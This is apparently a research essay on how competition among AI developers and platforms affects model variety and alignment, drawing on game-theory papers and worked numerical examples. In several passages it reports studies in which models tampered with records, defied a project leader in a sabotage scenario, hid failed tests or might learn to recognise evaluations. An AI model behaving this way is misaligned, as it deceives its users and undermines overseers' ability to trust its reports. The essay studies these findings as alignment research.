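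Buyers want different things on only some alignment-relevant traits. They disagree about how often a coding assistant should stop to ask permission, for example, so one developer could sell a cautious assistant and another a bold one. But hardly any buyer wants an assistant that lies to them, so there is no middle position on honesty to compete for. Every developer should want to make its models more honest, as far as buyers can tell the difference. The models would then become more alike, either because they were more honest or because they were better at seeming honest.

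### When users compete to be original

Raghavan's main subject is another kind of competition, among people who use AI tools to make things such as advertisements or illustrations. Each of them loses out when someone else produces the same thing. The competitors in his model are these users, and the laboratories matter only as suppliers of the tools. If C users produce the same answer, each receives:

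**payoff = value of the answer / C^γ**

The exponent γ sets the penalty for giving the same answer as other users. When γ is 1, users with the same answer share its value equally. As γ grows without limit, the value of a shared answer approaches zero.

Suppose two players can each give an answer worth 1.0 or an answer worth 0.7, and γ is 1. If both give the better answer, each gets 0.5, so either would gain by switching to the other answer and getting the full 0.7. Both would stick with the better answer only if the other were worth less than 0.5.

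The choice of tool matters because Raghavan assumes that each tool has a fixed ranking of the possible answers. A user can change the prompt or settings to make lower-ranked answers more common, but never more common than higher-ranked ones. Suppose tool A ranks the 1.0 answer first and tool B ranks the 0.7 answer first. If one player already uses A to get the 1.0 answer, the second player can use A to produce each answer half the time, for an average of 0.6, or use B and get 0.7 every time. The second player should therefore choose B, even though a benchmark that tests one answer at a time would rate it worse than A.

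Raghavan proves that in the one-tool version, adding players or raising the penalty makes answers more varied, though still less varied than would maximize the players' combined payoff. In the example, if the players can't coordinate and both choose at random, each settles on giving the better answer about 76% of the time, and they give the same answer in 64% of rounds. Their combined payoff would be highest if each gave the better answer only 59% of the time. Neither switches that often because part of the benefit of switching goes to the other player.

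To test this with real models, Raghavan had six small open models play Scattergories, a game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Another model judged whether the answers were valid. The players could adjust only the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The experiments mostly used the milder penalty, with γ at 1.

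A single player did best with Meta's Llama 3.1, whose answers were valid 92% of the time, compared with 68% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5. But Llama usually had only one good answer. At higher temperatures its answers varied more mainly because more of them were wrong, whereas Phi could produce many valid ones. With up to 15 players choosing between the two, a clear majority chose Phi once there was enough competition. Any two of the six models, even two from the same company, could share the market if there were enough players.

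Rewording the prompt was a poor substitute for switching models. Raghavan compared 33 combinations of prompt and temperature for each model, including prompts that asked for creative answers, and a clustering program still sorted all the results correctly by model. Image generators showed a similar pattern when four of them made app icons. The reward went to whoever came closest to a hidden target, and the generator that was best on average didn't take the whole market.

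Raghavan concludes that competition among users may lead developers to build more varied models. This is plausible for creative work, although the experiments used small models and nobody retrained a model in response to demand. But the demand is for original answers, and a company loses nothing when its competitor's assistant is honest too. So this kind of competition could produce models that write very different slogans but report failed tests equally often.

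### Platforms between developers and users

Many people use an app or a cloud service that has chosen a model for them. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) adds this layer. In its setup, developers supply models, each platform picks one, and users go to the platform whose model serves them best. A platform earns more when it attracts more users and serves them well. If several platforms tie, they split the users.

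Two of their examples have two platforms and two types of user, each making up half the population. The figures are scores for how well each model serves each type:

| | First market: model 1 | First market: model 2 | Second market: model 1 | Second market: model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type X users | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Type Y users | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.825 | 0.625 | 0.825 |
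| Outcome | One platform picks it | The other picks it | Nobody picks it | Both pick it |

The average scores are the same in both markets. In the first, if both platforms offered model 2, each would earn half of 0.825, or about 0.41. One of them could do better by switching to model 1, which would attract all the type X users and earn the platform half of 0.90, or 0.45. In the second market, model 1 isn't the best for anyone, so both platforms offer model 2. Different models stay in use because each serves some group best, even if only by a little.

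Adding a model can therefore make the market less varied. Wei and colleagues give a case in which a strong third model enters the first market, both platforms switch to it, and the average quality that users receive falls from 0.85 to 0.84. This would happen if the new model scored 0.95 for type X users and 0.73 for type Y users. Type X users gain a little, but type Y users lose the model that served them best, because no platform earns enough from them alone to keep it.

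In experiments with five image models, six groups of users and up to six platforms, adding models that were good at different things increased variety, but adding a strong model similar to the existing leader reduced it. Adding platforms tended to increase variety. This makes sense because, if ten platforms share one large group of users equally, one of them could do as well by being the only platform to serve a minority of little more than a tenth.

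For alignment, this suggests that variety depends on groups of buyers who want different conduct and can recognise it. A hospital group that insisted on a model that checks before acting could keep such a model on sale even if most customers preferred a faster one. But the theoretical model assumes that users know how well each platform serves them, and they don't know this when misconduct is hidden. The theoretical model also leaves out prices.

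### Choosing what to research

Developers choose which methods to try before they choose which product to sell. If every laboratory relies on the same method to align its models, that method may fail for all of them at once.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modeled this kind of bet as a contest in which two firms each pick a project. The more similar the projects, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together. The model assumes that projects far from the conventional approach cost more, and that society benefits only from the better of the two results, while the winning firm gets the whole market reward.

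A simplified example shows how this can make research too similar. Suppose two firms each choose a project with a 50% chance of success, and a solution is worth $100 million, which they share if both succeed. If they choose the same project, they succeed or fail together, so the problem gets solved half the time. If one firm switches to an unrelated project, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 75%. The switch is worth $25 million on average, but the firm that switches gets only half of that. The other half goes to its rival, which now shares the reward less often. If the unrelated project costs $20 million more, switching would be worthwhile for the two firms together, but neither will do it.

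Firms in such a race don't prefer similarity for its own sake. The firm in the example gains $12.5 million from being different, and would switch approaches if switching cost less than that. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society prefer correlated projects as such. Excess similarity arises when a different approach costs more or is less likely to work. Both would probably be true for an AI developer that gave up the training methods its staff and software are built around.

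Letina's *The road not taken* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, more intense competition leads to "more specialized R&D portfolios", with a greater variety of projects and less duplication. A merger reduces both variety and duplication. A likely reason is that two firms with the same discovery will undercut each other's prices until it earns them little.

The two results are compatible because Dasgupta and Maskin compare a competitive market with the ideal, while Letina compares markets with more and less competition. Competition could increase variety and still leave too little of it, although Letina finds that under some conditions a market produces the right amount or too much. Rewards in AI are also less concentrated than in a patent race, since several developers earn large revenues at once. This weakens the argument that models will be too similar but doesn't remove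 it, because a developer that tries an unusual safety method still bears the full cost and shares the benefit with others.

### How fast rivals catch up

In AI, developers of roughly equal ability certainly follow each other closely. In early November 2024, the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic were within 54 points of each other on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. Korinek and Vipra convert the gaps into chances of winning a vote:

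**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))**

OpenAI's model, in first place, had a 55% chance of beating Google's and a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's. By the same formula, it had a 71% chance of beating the original GPT-4, so a year and a half of progress made more difference than the choice of developer.

Korinek and Vipra take the small gaps as a sign that the models were close substitutes, which is probably right, but the votes alone don't establish it. Two models would each win about half the votes if they were identical, or if they were opposites and half the voters preferred each. The bunching of scores on knowledge tests, which they also report, is better evidence of similar ability.

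By then 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding. The race has remained close since. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. It estimates that open-weight models lag by about four months in 2026. The number of lead changes partly reflects release dates, because if developers improve at the same speed and take turns releasing models, each new model will lead for a few weeks.

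Several kinds of imitation could explain this speed, besides distillation:

- **Publication.** Researchers at Google Brain developed the transformer, and its rivals' language models use it too. Developers later became more secretive, but that didn't stop so many laboratories from passing GPT-4.
- **Staff moves.** Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had helped to found OpenAI. People take what they know with them, though moves can also create differences. Anthropic's founders left because they disagreed with OpenAI's increasingly commercial direction.
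- **Proof that something works.** Dasgupta and Maskin quote a history of the transistor which estimates that about 25 organisations could have made one in 1947 from the mere knowledge that it was possible. An impressive new model tells rivals the same thing, even if its developer publishes nothing.
- **Benchmarks.** A public score shows everyone who is behind and on which skills. OpenAI has repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place.

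Fast copying doesn't necessarily make the spread between models small. Suppose that before each release every developer closes a fraction k of its distance from a common target, and then makes changes of its own that are unrelated to its rivals'. If those changes add a variance of U each time, the variance between models settles at:

**variance = U / (1 − (1 − k)²)**

If the new changes have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, developers who close half the distance end up with a spread of 11.5 points. If they close 90% of it, the spread is still just over 10 points. Copying removes old differences, but the spread can't fall below what each new release adds.

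### Where developers still differ

Developers differ most visibly in how they make money. Most of the leading ones sell access to their models, while Meta gave its Llama models away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earns its money from advertising, so free models didn't undercut its main business, and that it had entered the market late and had little chance of selling a weaker model. They describe this as competition pushing the price to zero. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months. Rivals can match a price cut quickly, so price alone is unlikely to distinguish products for long.

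Specialisation may last longer. Businesses have favoured Claude for coding, as Kahn reported, and xAI benefits from its close relationship with the social network X. A developer that earns most of its revenue from programmers has reason to spend its training budget on long coding jobs, and its customers will care more about whether a model deletes their files than about how well it writes poems. But a lucrative speciality can also attract rivals.

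Of the ways developers set their models apart, publishing the character they intend for a model is the closest to alignment. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec set out different ideas of how a model should behave, and tests have found lasting differences in manner, such as Gemini's more confident statements.

One participant in a forum discussion argues that models should end up more alike than someone would guess from comparing the constitution with the Model Spec. The participant expects useful techniques to become widely known eventually, and companies under similar market pressures to want similar behaviour from their models, so that they use similar techniques to pursue similar goals. The participant allows for exceptions where companies have different customers or face different political constraints, as American and Chinese companies do.

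The part about techniques is stronger for alignment than for capability, because the leading laboratories encourage researchers to publish safety work but keep many of their other methods secret. The part about goals is weaker, because similar pressure produces similar goals only for behaviour that customers notice, and the company can still choose the rest. The prediction is also hard to test, because nobody has worked out how large a difference in behaviour the two documents imply. But at least one difference in behaviour is large. In the fraud scenario that Lynch and colleagues ran, both GPT models tampered with records much more often than any Claude model.

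### Equal ability, unequal conduct

Convergence in capability doesn't imply convergence in alignment. GLM-5.2, for example, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 but had weaker safeguards.

The formula for copying suggests why. A developer knows its model's benchmark scores before release, and can keep training until they match its rivals'. This makes U small for skills that everyone measures. Few developers or customers measure how often a model covers up a founder's secret payments, so an accidental change in that rate can reach the market unnoticed. Developers may also have no common target for the rate, because they can't copy a rival's result without knowing it.

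Models' behaviour can converge when it is visible, as it did when Gemini largely stopped complimenting users on their questions. If independent tests of tampering became as prominent as coding benchmarks, the gap between Claude and GPT on those tests would probably shrink too, though perhaps only because the models had learned to recognise them.

The premise that competition keeps models alike holds fairly well for measured ability and for habits that annoy many customers. There is little evidence that it holds where misconduct is hard to see, and the argument from low variation applies to hidden alignment only if the premise holds there.

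### Competition or technology?

Where models have become more alike, competition may not be the reason. Shared training text and a shared basic task could make models similar even if each developer had no competitors. For example, the answers of the open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 grew more alike during post-training, before the finished models could compete. Competition could still have influenced which training methods were popular enough for both to use.

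What might restore variety depends on why models are alike. If the cause is competition for the same customers, new groups of buyers with other demands could lead developers to make different models. If the cause is the technology, models would stay alike whoever bought them, and a developer would need different data or a different training method to make something distinct.

Researchers could separate the effects of competition from those of shared technology by comparing developers that use the same technology but don't compete for the same customers. They could follow several generations of models from publicly funded institutes and from commercial rivals, matched for computing power and training data, and run the same tests of ability and misconduct on all of them. Shared technology would be the likelier cause if the institutes' models became alike as quickly as the rivals' models, and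 competition would be if only the rivals' models became more alike. The institutes would have to avoid training on the companies' outputs or tuning for the benchmarks the companies favour, since either would indirectly expose their models to the effects of competition.

An easier test would use the arrival of a new public leaderboard. Researchers would measure how much models differ on the trait it ranks, before and after it becomes popular, and do the same for a similar trait that nobody ranks. If the spread shrank only for the ranked trait, that would point to competition, because the technology is the same for both. Scores would need to stay well below the maximum, because the differences between models disappear as they approach a perfect score, whatever the cause.

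## What buyers can gain from small differences

According to the argument from low variation, buyers' choices have little effect on alignment because shared technology and competition keep frontier models alike. Even if the models are alike, this conclusion may not follow, for two reasons. First, when models are equally capable, buyers lose less by choosing the better-behaved one. Second, there is a proof that competition between models with different faults can serve a user almost as well as an aligned model would.

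### Equal ability makes good conduct cheaper

Suppose a buyer thinks each harmful action cancels out three finished tasks. Two models each attempt 100 tasks, first in a market where their abilities differ and then in one where they are equal:

| | Tasks finished | Harmful actions | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal ability, model A | 90 | 6 | 72 |
| Unequal ability, model B | 70 | 2 | 64 |
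| Equal ability, model A | 90 | 6 | 72 |
| Equal ability, model B | 90 | 2 | 84 |

Model B behaves better by the same amount in both markets, but the buyer chooses it only in the second. In the first market, a buyer would choose B only if they gave one harmful action more weight than five finished tasks. In the second, they would choose B if they gave harmful actions any weight above zero. If different buyers' weights were spread evenly from 0 to 10, half of them would choose B in the first market and practically all would in the second. The average rate of harmful actions would be 4% in the first and 2% in the second.

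When models are equally able, buyers can choose between them on conduct even if their conduct is almost the same. If A took harmful actions in 2.4% of tasks and B in 2%, none of these buyers would give up 20 finished tasks for B, but nearly all would choose it if ability were equal. They would gain at most 0.4 percentage points, because equal ability doesn't make the difference in conduct any larger.

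The effect also depends on buyers picking one model outright. If a model's growth instead increases linearly with both its ability and its conduct, and the two are uncorrelated across models, closing the gaps in ability doesn't change the covariance between growth and conduct. Selection on conduct is then no stronger than before.

Ability and conduct may be unrelated. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), twelve models traded in a simulated market and emailed each other. The correlation between a model's profit rank when it worked alone and its rate of misaligned emails was −0.07, though twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. If the correlation were zero, the best-behaved model would have middling ability on average, so a buyer who chose purely on conduct would give up the difference in ability between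 the best model and a middling one. That difference is small only if the models are close in ability.

### What buyers give weight to

Equal ability helps only if buyers care about conduct, and they may choose the cheaper model instead. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites OpenRouter data from May to September 2025, when closed models handled about 80% of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 per million and reached some 90% of the closed models' performance. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had 23% of the traffic, although their total use had grown. The two shares don't cover exactly the same models, but that probably doesn't explain such a large fall.

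However, *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that price had fairly little effect on demand overall, and that many users paid more for quality, capability or stability. Hobbyists moved to cheap models, while companies with critical tasks kept paying high prices.

Surveys of businesses show similar results. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers in July 2026 and found that their criteria centred on accuracy, security and compliance. A press release from the analyst firm Futurum reported that data handling and privacy controls (51%) ranked above price (45%) as criteria for choosing a vendor. These are stated preferences, and few of them concern whether a model lies about its work.

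In a consumer privacy experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), 610 people decided whether to let an AI system personalise an online shop. When they knew the probability of a data leak, about half accepted, as many as when there was no privacy risk. When they didn't know the probability, the privacy risk put many more people off. If people react to misconduct the same way, a vendor that publishes its model's misconduct rate might win customers from one that doesn't, even if the rates are equal.

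Economists can estimate the weights with a discrete-choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in several features. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used this method to study which ethical principles people want AI systems to follow. To study misconduct, economists could offer buyers models with different prices, task scores and rates of unauthorised action, and estimate how much lower a task score buyers would accept for a lower rate of unauthorised action.

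Buyers have the least reason to care about a model's harms when those harms fall on someone else. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) argues that deceptive product claims and disinformation usually harm the public, while the organisations using the models pay only if a court finds them liable. A company that profits from misleading its customers could even prefer a dishonest model, and if models were equally able, it could choose one without giving up any ability.

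### Models with different faults

The second objection doesn't require any model on sale to be well aligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several medical models, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each model's objective rewards both patients' recovery and prescriptions of its sponsor's drug.

Suppose there are three drugs and three models, and each model overrates a different drug, its sponsor's, by 0.3. The average of their ratings overrates every drug by 0.1, so the order of the drugs doesn't change. Although every model is biased, the average ranks the drugs as the doctor would if she knew all the facts.

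The general condition uses utility functions, which assign a number between 0 and 1 to each action in each situation according to how much someone wants it. Let u be the user's utility function and U₁, U₂ and so on those of the models or their developers. The condition is that there are weights w, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that:

**|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c − u| ≤ ε, for every action in every situation**

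In the drug example, each weight is a third, c is −0.1 and the error ε is zero. The weights have to exist, but nobody needs to know what they are.

Collina and colleagues assume that each developer commits to a model and that the user then decides how to use the models on offer. In equilibrium, no developer could get an outcome it prefers by changing its model alone. They prove three guarantees for every such equilibrium:

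| What the user does | What else must be true | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the models and makes the best use of what she learns | An aligned model could tell her enough to find her best action | At most 2ε worse than with an aligned model |
| Consults all the models, reports her estimates honestly, and picks better options more often | Her information and the models' must be substitutes, so that each adds less once she has the other | At most 2ε worse than with full information, plus terms for errors in her estimates and choices |
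| Tests all the models, then uses only the best one | Nothing more | At most 2ε worse than with an aligned model |

The proof for a user who picks one model is short:

1. Suppose she does more than 2ε worse than she would with an aligned model.
2. Any developer could then win her over by offering exactly what an aligned model would.
3. In equilibrium no developer gains by doing so. Each must therefore like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one.
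4. The weighted average of the developers' utilities must then also be at least as high for the present outcome.
5. But that average, apart from the constant, is within ε of her own utility. She can't lose more than 2ε, which contradicts the first step.

If ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain comes from what developers offer when a rival could win the user over. It doesn't depend on a change in the average trait of the models in use, which the Price equation measures. So users may still benefit from competition even if selection on a trait is weak.

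### Which users fit the assumptions?

Many buyers use several models. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* describes a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, most of whom used several. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that users of the same app also used a mix of models. But the first two guarantees require a buyer to compare models' advice on the same decision, and a firm that writes code with one model and letters with another isn't doing that.

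Other buyers mostly rely on one model. Demirer and colleagues found this for most firms, and it is also true of many consumers. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 85.7% of consumers used ChatGPT and 77.4% used Gemini, but 58.2% named ChatGPT as their main assistant and 25.4% named Gemini. The guarantee for users who pick one model fits these buyers better, provided they can test how well each model would serve them before they choose. They can't do this for flaws that show up only after the purchase.

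The guarantees also require developers to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's, so the condition holds exactly. But if each lawyer plans as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict on the prior odds anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones acquitted. The judge then averages 1.67 instead of 2.

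The theory assumes that developers care only about what the user ends up doing, whether or not she uses their model, but in real markets they also want revenue. This assumption suits a drug company that wants to sell drugs better than it suits a company that sells access to a model. The theory also assumes that users and developers work out their best strategies in a very complicated game, which Collina and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

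### Personas, films and opinions

To test whether the condition is plausible, Collina and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini play an ordinary person and score 1,000 ethical scenarios from 0 to 100. These scores stood for the user's utility. Another model then reworded the prompt in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the scenarios again under each version. The researchers found the non-negative weights on these new sets of scores that best reproduced the user's scores, then tested the weights on other scenarios. With all 100 versions, the weighted combination had an average squared error about 52% below that of the best single version.

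For films, where the target was real people's average ratings, the reduction was about 75%, or 71% when the weights had to add up to 1. The simple average of the personas did worse than the best single persona.

They also used nine real language models, from 2023 or earlier, and people's answers to opinion surveys on topics such as gender, race and climate. The best weighted combination again came closer to an individual's answers than the best single model did.

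These results don't show that ε is small. The theory needs a limit on the largest error for any action in any situation, but the experiments measured average error. Halving a large average error can still leave some individual errors large.

Collina and colleagues also calculated equilibria for three small artificial markets, one of them based on film ratings, with up to six developers. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, the user gained significantly from having two developers instead of one. So competition can help even with few developers, though these simulated developers were designed to have different aims.

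### A tilt that every model shares

Suppose a user rates a safe action 0.2 higher than a risky one. One model rates it 0.1 higher and another rates it 0.3 higher. The average of the two models' differences is 0.2, the same as the user's.

Now suppose something common to both models, such as their training data, shifts each preference by −0.3. The first model then prefers the risky action by 0.2, and the second is indifferent. Every weighted average of the two preferences lies between −0.2 and 0. No combination with non-negative weights favours the safe action, even if the weights don't add up to 1. Adding the constant c doesn't change this, because it raises both actions equally.

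No choice of weights comes closer to the user's preference than the second model alone, which misses it by 0.2. If c splits this error evenly between the two actions, ε is 0.1. The guarantee then limits the user's loss to 0.2, which is exactly what she loses by taking the risky action, so it doesn't rule that action out.

The two models differ by 0.2, as they did before the tilt, so the amount of variation doesn't determine whether the condition holds. Two nearly identical models that prefer the safe action by 0.19 and 0.21 would satisfy it perfectly, because the user's preference lies between theirs. Similarity is harmful when the models' shared bias is large compared with the differences between them.

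Models may well ask for permission either more or less often than a user wants. Their errors on honesty are probably mostly toward too little of it, because hardly any assistant is too honest.

Collina and colleagues offer a reason to expect the condition to hold. If each developer aims at the user's utility and misses at random, the errors cancel out as the number of models grows. Their formula for a sufficient number is:

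**number of models > ln(2 × actions × situations / δ) / (2ε²)**

Here δ is the accepted chance that the condition fails. With 10 actions, 100 situations, ε at 0.05 and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 2,100 models. Fewer may be enough in practice, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. The derivation also requires errors that are independent and average to zero. A shared bias violates this, and adding models with the same bias doesn't remove it. Studies have found that models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, which makes a shared bias plausible, although these studies measured knowledge more than conduct.

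The experiments with personas are a poor test for shared tilts. In the ethics experiment, GPT-4.1 mini produced both the user's scores and the personas', so any bias built into the model would probably affect both, and the comparison could miss it. The film experiment is a better test because its target came from people. If the personas' errors there had been independent and averaged zero, the simple average of 100 personas should have been very accurate. It did worse than the best single persona, so the personas probably shared a bias, which the chosen weights partly corrected.

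A variation on these experiments used six quite different prompts per task to create the personas. The ethics personas included a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate. The results were similar, but such prompts may still not reproduce the biases that rival developers' models share. The opinion study is better evidence because it used nine real models, but they are much older than today's models, and the study tested opinions, not misconduct.

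### Users who want different things

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to many users. They assume that each developer cares about each user's actions separately, and that each user's preferences about their own actions are close to a weighted sum of the developers' preferences about those actions, with no negative weights. These assumptions only need to hold for some group of the developers.

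If developers can personalise their models, every user does nearly as well in every equilibrium as they would with an aligned model that has the information common to that group of developers. This guarantee can fail completely if developers must offer everyone the same model.

For example, suppose two users each need a fact that both developers know. A user gets 0.9 with the fact, and without it she plays safe and gets 0.1. The first developer gains 1/3 if user 1 acts correctly and 2/3 if user 2 plays safe. The second developer's gains are the same with the users swapped. If both developers stay silent, both users play safe and each developer gets 2/3. If either developer tells both users the fact, both act correctly and each developer gets only 1/3, so both developers stay silent. With personalised models, the first developer would tell user 1 and the second would tell user 2, and both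 users would get 0.9.

Personalisation also protects existing users' guarantee from newcomers with unusual preferences, who can void it when everyone shares a common model. In this theory, open-weight models and anonymous access through an interface count as common models, while a chatbot that remembers its users can be personalised. But if a model behaves differently for each user, a published test is a weaker guide to how it will treat any one of them.

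Collina and colleagues tested this version of the condition on survey answers from demographic groups. Combinations of models matched the groups' answers better as the number of models grew, but some groups remained harder to match than others. Among political groups, "very conservative" Americans were consistently the hardest to match. The same set of models can therefore come closer to meeting the condition for some users than for others.

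### Variation that buyers create

A buyer can also change a model's behaviour with instructions. In the example of the shared tilt, suppose an instruction to choose the safer option raises both models' preference for it by 0.4. Their preferences become 0.2 and 0.4, and the first model matches the user exactly.

Instructions take little effort to write, so a buyer can try many sets of them on one model. Suppose the rates of harmful action under 100 sets of instructions have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and a correlation of 0.8 because the underlying model is the same. By the earlier formula for choosing among correlated models, the best set would reduce the rate by about 4.5 points, almost as much as choosing among five independent models. The buyer would need long trials, though, because the best result in short trials might be due to luck.

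This approach works only for faults that the buyer knows about and the model will correct when asked. A buyer who doesn't know that a model hides failed tests has no reason to write an instruction against it, and a model that hides them may ignore one. Training also affects how obedient a model is, and every model tested in Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario sometimes defied its project leader.

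Fine-tuning can change a model more than instructions can, and the experiments with RoBERTa suggest that it needn't alter many weights. Buyers can retrain an open-weight model freely, but they can fine-tune a closed one only as far as its developer allows. Buyers can also reward only the behaviour they see, so fine-tuning may make a model look better without removing a hidden fault. They may also train for something other than alignment. *Moloch's Bargain* reports experiments in which optimising models for market success made them misaligned, so companies that tune their models to sell more could increase variation by making some of them less aligned.
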